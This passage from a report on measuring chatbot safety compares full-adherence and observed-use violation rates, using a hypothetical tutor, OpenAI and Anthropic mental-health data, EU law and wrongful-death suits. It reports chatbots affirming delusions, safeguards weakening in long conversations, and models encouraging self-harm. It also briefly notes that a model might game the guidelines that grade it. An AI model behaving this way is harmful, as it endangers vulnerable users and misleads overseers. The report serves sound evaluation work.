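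The correction works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. If it believed the specificity was 99.95%, it would calculate a rate of about 0.16%. At 99.8%, it would get a negative rate, which is impossible. A thousand hand-labelled conversations are too few to distinguish these values, because a grader with 99.9% specificity makes an average of one false flag per thousand and could easily make none or three. The company would need to label tens of thousands.

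Having people read all of the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest usually takes less work. Reading the 1,899 flagged conversations would identify the 900 real violations among them. The 100 violations that the grader missed are much harder to find, because a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain only one on average.

False flags can also hide an improvement. If an update cut the true rate by 70%, from 0.1% to 0.03%, the share of flagged conversations would fall by only 33%, because the false flags would hardly change.

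Even if the grader's error rates were known exactly, the estimate would still have some sampling uncertainty. If the company graded 100,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07% to 0.13%.

A sample with no violations still gives an upper bound on the violation rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below that. The bound is about 0.3% after a thousand conversations without a violation, and about one in a million after three million. This assumes that the grader detects every violation. If it detects only 90% of them, the bound rises to about 3.3/n.

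### Risk per conversation and per user

A rate of 0.1% per conversation sounds low, but a student who uses the tutor every school day has nearly 200 conversations a year. If they are independent, her chance of at least one violation in 200 conversations is

**1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%**

The independence assumption fails when the same few users keep deviating. Suppose 1% of students press for answers all year and get a solution in 10% of their conversations, while the tutor never gives one to anyone else. The average is still 0.1% per conversation, and a school of 1,000 students still has about 200 violations a year. However, ten students account for all of them, with about 20 each, so the share of students affected is 1% instead of 18%.

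The company can tell these situations apart only by sampling students and following each one through the year. It also has to account for clustering when it reports uncertainty, because 20 conversations with one student provide less information than one conversation with each of 20 students. If a thousand conversations without a violation came from 50 students, there is about a 60% chance that none of the persistent students was among them, and the 3/n bound would be misleadingly low.

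### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published live estimates for more serious conversations, in which ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity, which in the terms above is a problem of sensitivity.

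On October 3, OpenAI updated the default model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compared the new version with the one from August 15. The table includes its estimates from live traffic and its scores on deliberately difficult test conversations. The last row gives the fall in failures, calculated from the two test scores above it.

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
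|---|---|---|---|
| **Weekly users showing signs** | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| **Messages showing signs** | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| **Fall in inadequate responses, live** | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| **Hard test: August model passes** | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| **Hard test: October model passes** | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| **Fall in failures on the hard test** | 89% | 61% | 94% |

"Inadequate" here means that a response did not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, so the category includes minor shortcomings as well as dangerous advice.

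The first two rows describe users, not violations by the model. They do not clearly describe user deviation either. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can be a supportive place to work through feelings, so someone who tells it about suicidal thoughts may be using it as intended.

These figures don't give an observed-use rate, because OpenAI published the relative fall in inadequate responses without the rates before and after. A 65% fall could be from 20% of sensitive conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, and the number of people who received a bad answer would be ten times higher in the first case.

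The share of users is easier to turn into a number of people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied 0.15% by 900 million weekly users to get more than 1.35 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The 900 million figure comes from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months after the 0.15% figure, so the calculation assumes the share stayed the same as the number of users changed.

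It also depends on OpenAI's classifiers. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If only 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, about 92% of the flags from the grader in the tutor example would be wrong. OpenAI gives neither the accuracy of its classifiers nor confidence intervals for its live estimates, so outsiders can't correct those estimates. It warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

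Human grading wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than the older GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The correction formula assumes that each response has a true label, and for about a quarter of these responses the right label is unclear.

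### Why the live estimates and test scores differ

The hard tests, like the Challenging Prompts in OpenAI's replay study, are built around cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, so the August model's 27% score doesn't mean it failed nearly three quarters of users with signs of psychosis or mania.

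Selecting cases this way can also exaggerate the improvement, because some of the old models' failures will have been due to chance, as with the hardest shopping tasks in the comparison of simulated and real customers. This may partly explain why failures fell by 89% on the mental-health test but by only 65% in live traffic.

For self-harm and suicide, however, the two falls are nearly the same, at 61% and 65%. The choice of test matters here too. In the *Addendum*'s separate scores, failures fell by 47% in conversations about the intent to self-harm and by 44% on requests for instructions.

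The live figures also reflect changes other than the new model. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and redirected some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the live improvement in self-harm conversations to additional safeguards as well as the new model. A hard test of the model alone would not measure the effect of redirecting conversations. However, both models receive the same messages in the test, while the live figures compare different conversations from different weeks. If people with milder problems made up more of the traffic in October, the rate of inadequate responses could have fallen without any change to the model.

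OpenAI uses the same written guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance. This is sensible, but if the guidelines reward something that doesn't help people in distress, the model could learn to do it and both kinds of measure would improve.

Randomly assigning users to the old or new model, as in an A/B test, solves the problem of changing traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early results from such tests and compares them with the hard tests:

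| Model and subject | Hard test | Early live measurement |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance** | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |
| **GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance** | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| **GPT-5.1 Thinking, mental health** | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| **GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health** | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |

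In the first row, the new model did worse than its predecessor on the hard test but better with real users. OpenAI describes the hard cases as typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. So a new model could be worse at recovering after a conversation has gone wrong but better at keeping ordinary conversations from going wrong.

Confidence in most of the live results is low because there were few bad responses. Suppose the old model gives one inadequate response per 100,000 conversations and the new one gives half as many. A million conversations with each should produce about ten failures from the old model and five from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is why OpenAI continues to measure after launch.

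### Long and repeated conversations

Long conversations are a small part of most samples, even if they contain most of the violations. Suppose 99% of the tutor's conversations have four replies, with a 0.01% risk of a violation per reply, and the other 1% have 400 replies, with a 0.1% risk per reply. The long conversations then account for about half of all replies and 91% of violations, but a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about ten of them. The company could sample long conversations more heavily and reweight them, as in a replay.

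OpenAI has mostly used tests to measure this problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce failures. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further gains from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations:

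| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one long conversation** | 50% | 16% |
| **Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant)** | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the scores before and after, which makes these percentages hard to interpret. If the 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 64% to 96%, leaving 4% unsafe. None of the four figures comes from live traffic, so they don't show how often the safeguards still weaken in real conversations.

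The second row shows results for a new feature called safety summaries. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model writes a short factual note, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations with the same person. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous even in a conversation where they did nothing unusual. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

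The feature also shows a limit of grading conversations one at a time. A user may say on Monday that they intend to hurt a colleague, then ask an ordinary-looking question about the colleague's routine on Thursday. A grader who sees only Thursday's conversation would probably accept the model's answer. To detect this failure, an evaluator has to grade the user's history, which requires access to much more private information.

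### Measurements from Claude

Anthropic has published estimates from traffic on its chatbot Claude, using a tool its developers describe as privacy-preserving. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool, which uses AI models to analyse conversations and report patterns across many users, so researchers don't have to read individual chats.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgment or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was potential distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's delusion that the government was following them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely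 vulnerable.

These rates measure the potential for harm. For stronger evidence, the researchers looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. In 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), they found signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief. They regard this as a lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

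The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. A smaller model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and in a check it kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of a problem. If it also missed 10% of the conversations in which harm had happened, the true rate would be about 0.053%, just outside the interval.

The main grader's validation is also less reassuring than it sounds. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). But a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on everything except severe cases, which matter most here.

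The filter also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The estimates therefore exclude much of what this report calls adversarial deviation, so they measure something narrower than the full observed-use rate. That suits a study of harm to users, but adding these rates to an estimate of misuse without checking for overlap and gaps would be a mistake.

The results varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of traffic, so if many programmers moved to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if its behavior stayed the same.

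Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations. Their share of user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different people had started giving feedback.

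An earlier study shows how much these figures depend on definitions. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations and excluded those focused on creative work, such as stories and fictional dialogue. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), 2.9% of conversations were "affective", a category that includes emotional support and advice. OpenAI's 0.03% for emotional reliance is about a hundred times lower, but it counts messages instead of conversations and includes only potentially unhealthy attachment, so the two figures don't show which chatbot's users are more dependent on it. Excluding stories could also remove conversations in which people describe their own distress as fiction.

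### Conversations that users donate

Independent researchers, who can't sample a company's private traffic, can ask users for their transcripts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their chatbot use. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the messages in 28 categories, including suicidal thoughts and chatbots claiming to be sentient.

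Two researchers then read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. Without this check, they would have overstated the number of violent messages by 62%. They couldn't estimate how many messages the model had missed, because their validation sample included only ten random messages per category, far too few to find something so rare.

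After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These percentages are alarming, but the researchers recruited these users because something had gone wrong, and excluded transcripts without signs of delusions. The study therefore can't estimate how common such failures are among all users.

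The message counts can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures either. Even if users wrote only half of the messages, the 69 that expressed suicidal thoughts would be about 0.035% of users' messages, below OpenAI's 0.05% for all users. This group is unlikely to have been less troubled than the average ChatGPT user, but OpenAI counted implicit signs, while Moore and colleagues required explicit statements and set a high threshold for flagging them.

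The transcripts are more useful for studying how conversations develop. When a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The researchers clustered their uncertainty estimates by participant so that a few very active people wouldn't make the evidence look stronger than it is. They can't tell whether romance prolonged the conversations or longer conversations led to romance. Either way, a test that ends after a few turns would miss much of this behaviour.

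*DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, also argues for using long conversations with vulnerable people, on the grounds that general collections of chat logs don't capture them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of harm. Such reports can reveal outcomes that never appear in a chat, but they can't give a rate of harm without a count of the people who used chatbots safely.

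### Harm and users outside the sample

NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided in ChatGPT for months without telling her family or her therapist how serious her distress was. Her parents learned about the conversations only months after her death, when a friend looked at her laptop. A grader could have assessed every reply in those conversations without learning what happened to her. To measure such outcomes, researchers would have to link conversations to health records or follow up with users, and both would need strong privacy protections.

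Some conversations never reach a grader. OpenAI's replay study excluded users who did not let the company use their data to improve its models. Suppose 30% of the tutor's students opt out and encounter violations in 0.3% of conversations, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. The true rate is 0.16%, but the company running the tutor will measure 0.1% no matter how many conversations it samples. It could ask some of the students who opted out to take part in a separate study, though the ones who agree may differ from the ones who don't.

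Companies also choose which live figures to publish. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covered OpenAI's first report on teenage users. Besides the daily average in the title, it gave a figure for long sessions: less than 2% of teenage users spent more than three hours on ChatGPT without a break. The average is reassuring about typical use, but the long sessions are more relevant to safeguards that weaken over time. OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some would have stopped anyway, so to measure the reminders' effect, the company would need a randomly chosen group that didn't receive them.

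On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published its own assessment of ChatGPT's teen mode, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The mode is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations, but testers received no alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished before then. According to The Indian Express, Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to be active, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

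A dozen test accounts can't show how often alerts fail for real families, and OpenAI's usage figures don't measure this. In a separate article, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media asks how often the system fails to send an alert, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. OpenAI could answer the first question, which is about sensitivity, by having people read a sample of teenagers' conversations that produced no alert.

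Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized records of harmful conversations with independent researchers, along with borderline cases that led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would help researchers check how a company's grader separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. The researchers would also need a random sample of unflagged conversations to find out what the grader misses.

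## Choosing a measure for a decision

A company may get different results for its AI tutor from a written test, a human trial, a replay and a month of live monitoring. Which result it should use depends on what it is deciding.

| Decision | Measure | Method | Error from using the other rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repairing a system prompt** | Full-adherence rate, plus the violation rate for each kind of deviation | Written test with the same messages before and after | The observed-use rate can change because the users changed |
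| **Choosing between two models** | Observed-use rate among the product's own users | Replay before release, then an A/B test | The full-adherence rate can rank the models the wrong way round |
| **Approving a release** | Forecast of the observed-use rate | Replay or simulated users, then a limited release | The full-adherence rate leaves out failures that deviation brings about |
| **Warning users** | Both rates, with the main deviations named | Human trial that records what people do afterwards | Either rate alone misleads some of the readers |
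| **Judging a deployed product** | Observed-use rate of violations and harm | Live monitoring and follow-up of users | The full-adherence rate excuses harm that occurred |
| **Assessing catastrophic misuse** | A determined user's chance of success, with and without the model | Red-teaming and uplift trials | Both averages hide the danger |

### Repairs and comparisons

Suppose the company edits model B's system prompt, and the edit cuts the violation rate among ordinary deviators from 6% to 4%. The edit goes live in exam week, when 30% of students deviate in ordinary ways instead of 17%, and only 67% adhere. The observed-use rate is now 0.67 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.03 × 30%, or about 2.4%. This is slightly above the usual 2.32%, so an engineer who looked only at live results might undo the edit, even though the rate that week would have been about 3.0% without it.

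A written test avoids this mistake because the messages stay the same. But it can't show whether the new wording annoys students into pressing for answers, so an edit that passes should still go to a randomly chosen half of the students first.

When the company chooses between two models, the observed-use rate matters most, because the company can't choose more patient students. In the worked example, model B was safer in use, although model A was safer under full adherence.

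Published rates for different products are much harder to compare. Suppose model A runs at the first school in that example, with an observed-use rate of 3.06%, and B runs at the better-behaved school, with a rate of 0.90%. B looks more than three times as safe only because its students behave better. A's rate at that school would have been 0.84%, slightly lower than B's. A consumer group could make a fair comparison by recruiting students and randomly assigning them to the two products.

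### Releases, warnings and products in use

A company deciding whether to approve a release needs a forecast because nobody has used the new version yet. If the company allows violations in at most 1% of conversations, model B passes on its full-adherence rate of 0.70% but fails on its observed-use rate of 2.32%. Over a million conversations, the difference between these rates is 16,200 conversations with a complete solution.

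The forecast should also be well below the limit. In OpenAI's replay study, the median forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the actual rate could be 1.2% when the forecast was 0.8%. Releasing the tutor to a few schools first would let the company check the forecast.

Regulators may have to make the same decision with less information. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn against treating a system prompt as the main evidence that a model is safe. A regulator who did so would certify the developer's intent, even if the model ignored the prompt. They recommend testing outputs, repeating the tests after every change to the prompt or its setting, and checking for unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe replies. A full-adherence test meets their main recommendation because it examines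 outputs, but a regulator who relied on it alone would still be basing approval on what the operator intended users to do.

Warnings should include both rates, as the contraceptive tables do, so that readers know how well the product works when they follow the instructions and when they forget to. But being careful is not always enough, because users may not know what to be careful about. In the trial of medical advice, many left out symptoms, perhaps because they didn't know which ones mattered. A warning to "mention how suddenly the pain started" would help them more than either percentage.

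The company could test separately whether people act on a warning by showing it to a random half of users and comparing everyone in the two groups, including people who never read it. Comparing only the readers with everyone else would repeat the mistake of the naive per-protocol analysis, because people who read warnings are probably more careful to begin with.

For a product already in use, the observed-use rate is the natural measure because it counts the violations that occur, including the copied homework that teachers receive. Deviating students account for about 83% of model B's violations, and a full-adherence rate replaces their results with an estimate of what would have happened if they had complied.

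### The case for the full-adherence rate

The full-adherence rate is most useful for finding faults in the system. If an AI tutor gives complete solutions to students who ask only for hints, the company can't blame the students' impatience or trickery. The rate also allows a fairer comparison of products with different users, provided the evaluator applies it to the same population. It gives someone who intends to follow the instructions a better idea of what to expect.

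Medicine has a precedent for wanting such a figure. Hernán and colleagues note that doctors, patients and regulators are often interested in the effect of a treatment taken according to the protocol. People who complain that non-adherence "biases" a trial's result towards zero are comparing the result with that effect.

The operator usually decides what counts as adherence, so it can lower the full-adherence rate by tightening its terms. Suppose the company adds a rule to its terms allowing only two requests for help with each problem. Any violation after a third request now involves a deviating student, so the full-adherence rate falls even though the tutor and the students behave exactly as before. With strict enough terms, the company could bring the rate close to zero.

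This would be harder if the company had to define adherence realistically and publish the share of users who meet the definition. The rate describes how the tutor works for most students if 80% of them adhere, but for very few if only 3% do, and the company would then have few conversations from which to estimate it. In either case, the rate is a good tool for finding faults but would be a poor defence of the product unless someone other than the operator had approved the definition.

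### The case for the observed-use rate

The observed-use rate includes every violation, whoever was at fault. Adding a rule to the terms of service lowers an operator's rate only if the rule changes what users or the model do.

Measuring safety under realistic use also requires fewer assumptions than measuring it under full compliance. According to Hernán and colleagues, a randomized trial without missing data can estimate the effect of assignment under essentially no assumptions, while estimating the effect of following the protocol requires further assumptions that the trial's data can't confirm. Similarly, a company monitoring its AI tutor needs a random sample and an accurate grader, but it doesn't have to guess how an impatient student would have fared with more patience.

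However, the company can also lower the rate by banning difficult users. If it bans the 3% of students who are adversarial, model B's rate falls from 2.32% to 1.42 / 0.97, or about 1.46%. If it also bans everyone who has ever pressed for an answer, the rate falls to 0.5%. Banning abusive users may be reasonable, but the banned students may do their homework with a chatbot that has no guardrail. In that case, the copying continues but no longer appears in the company's figures. A tutor that refused nearly every request would also have a low violation rate, even though it would be of little use to students.

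A trial can deal with the first problem by following everyone who was offered the tutor, including students who were later banned or gave up. Ordinary monitoring stops tracking those students, so the company should at least report how many there were. The second problem requires a separate measure of unnecessary refusals.

### When one user could do great damage

Both rates are averages over many people, which makes them unsuitable when a single success could be disastrous. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom want to cause mass casualties. Each has an independent 3% chance of getting help that makes a real difference. The chance that at least one succeeds in getting it is

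**1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%**

An update then halves the share of users who encounter an ordinary violation, from 1% to 0.5%, but raises each determined user's chance of success to 30%. The observed-use rate falls by about half, because three expected successes among 100 million users add only 0.000003 percentage points. But the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The full-adherence rate doesn't capture this increase either, because it assumes that all ten determined users comply.

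In principle, an evaluator could weight each violation by the damage it might do. That would require estimating how many people want to cause a catastrophe, how likely they are to complete the rest of their plan, and how many people they would harm. A tenfold error in any of these estimates would change the result tenfold.

It is easier to ask what a determined person could do with the model that he couldn't do without it. An attack success rate covers part of this if the testers state how many attempts they allowed. But as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, red-teaming usually ends when harmful content appears, before anyone has found out whether a person could use it. They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

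**U = performance with AI / performance without AI**

If 2% of participants complete a task without the model and 10% complete it with the model, the ratio U is 5. If nobody completes it without the model and someone does with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign that the model has made something newly possible and so deserves the closest scrutiny.

The ratio can be unreliable in small trials. If each group has 50 people, and one person succeeds with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, even though the true success rate without the model could be almost 6%. Evaluators should therefore publish both success rates and their uncertainty along with the ratio.

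The choice of participants matters too. Analysing only those who kept attending, as one analysis of the Active Site trial did, selects more persistent people but doesn't turn beginners into experts. A company also can't test against an adversary with unlimited skill, time and money, since almost any safeguard might fail. It has to specify the adversary it is worried about before the test starts.

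### Foreseeable misuse in EU law

Lawmakers have also had to decide how much deviation a company must prepare for. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider." The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, and it depends on the provider's advertising, sales statements, instructions and technical documents. A company that advertises its tutor as a quick way to finish homework may therefore struggle to argue that asking for answers falls outside the intended purpose.

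The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems." The definition doesn't include the user's intent, so it can cover both ordinary and adversarial deviation. A tired student begging for the answer is easy to foresee. A widely shared social media trick for defeating the guardrail is probably foreseeable too, but a completely new attack may not be.

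Under Article 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), providers of high-risk systems must evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also consider risks identified through monitoring after release. A full-adherence test alone would miss the risks of misuse. An observed-use rate could also miss some of them, because people may not yet have misused the product in every foreseeable way, and an average can hide a rare but serious kind of misuse. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so providers need to consider how serious the harm would be as well as how often a rule fails.

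Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. A tutor that evaluates students' learning for a school would probably count as high-risk, but one that only offers hints might not. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including some in education. The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the amended date as 2 December 2027, with an extension to 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

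Responsibility can also pass to the organisation that uses the system. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant, Copilot, and an employee at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. This could count as changing the system's intended purpose, which would give the employer the duties of a high-risk provider. But Microsoft could easily foresee this use, since it wrote a rule against it. The definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse don't specify when foreseeable misuse becomes a new purpose.

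### The Raine case

A California court may have to decide whether a user's breach of the terms reduces a chatbot company's responsibility. Maria and Matt Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

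OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron quotes the company as attributing the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use." OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms, which prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also said that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

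The word "unforeseeable" matters because California's model jury instructions treat misuse as a full defence to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. In August 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions (*OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*). That was four months after Adam's death, so the statement alone doesn't show what OpenAI knew while he was using the product. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so such conversations are plainly foreseeable now.

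The product may also have encouraged the behaviour that OpenAI calls misuse. In a memorandum filed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for several other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and tendency to affirm users' emotions fostered psychological dependence. If they are right, the design caused some of the deviation, just as useless hints provoke demands from students.

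On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the Raine case coordinated with 11 others in San Francisco. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a coordination trial judge took over, and did not address in his order whether Adam had misused ChatGPT. The proceeding has since grown to 19 lawsuits, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. As of early October 2026, there appear to be no reports of a trial date or a ruling on the misuse argument.

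In a federal wrongful-death suit, Judge Seeborg refused to wait for related California proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his explanation that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A company's overall violation rate would be little help in assessing either risk.

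The other case concerns a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan for stopping her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes her family's argument that OpenAI's published rules let users override its guidance on medical advice but not its rule against reproducing copyrighted text. It is hard to call overriding a rule deviation if the operator allows it. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

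An observed-use rate should include conversations like Adam's, whoever wins these cases. It has to cover what happened to both careful and careless users, even if a court divides responsibility between a company and a user.

### NIST's ARIA programme

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme intended to measure several kinds of use. ARIA combines model testing, which checks an application's claimed capabilities, with red-teaming and with field testing, in which people use the application as they ordinarily would.

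One scenario in the pilot, ARIA 0.1, involves an application that discusses television programmes without giving away the plot. Model testing can check whether the application keeps the ending secret when the user asks an ordinary question. Red-teamers can find out how hard the ending is to extract. Field testing may reveal deviation that the model testers and red-teamers didn't think of, such as a viewer who guesses the murderer and asks the application to confirm the guess.

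Using all three methods on the same application helps to explain the results. If violations are rare in field testing but red-teamers cause them easily, the low rate depends on users' good behaviour. Field testers still know they are in a study, and the organisers decide whom to recruit, so the violation rate in field testing may differ from the rate after release. NIST also intended the pilot to try out its testing environment, so the pilot is better evidence about the method than about which application is safest.

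### What to report

Anyone who publishes a safety rate should give enough detail for readers to tell which decision it suits. The prompt needs especially careful documentation, and Neumann and colleagues recommend recording its versions, the reasons for each change and who approved it. In the example below, which uses one conversation with model B from each of 4,000 students, the observed-use rate is 2.32% and the full-adherence rate is 0.70%.

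| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| **Population** | All students at the school who opened the tutor, including any later banned |
| **Instructions in force** | Version 12 of the system prompt, unchanged throughout |
| **Definition of deviation** | Demanding a complete solution, leaving the subject or trying to defeat the guardrail |
| **How deviating cases are counted** | Observed use: as they occurred. Full adherence: estimated from adherent students with the same kind of problem |
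| **Unit** | Conversations with at least one complete solution |
| **Period** | September to December |
| **Uncertainty (95% interval)** | Observed use: 1.9% to 2.8%. Full adherence: roughly 0.3% to 1.1%, if adherent and deviating students with the same kind of problem are otherwise alike. Neither interval includes grader errors |
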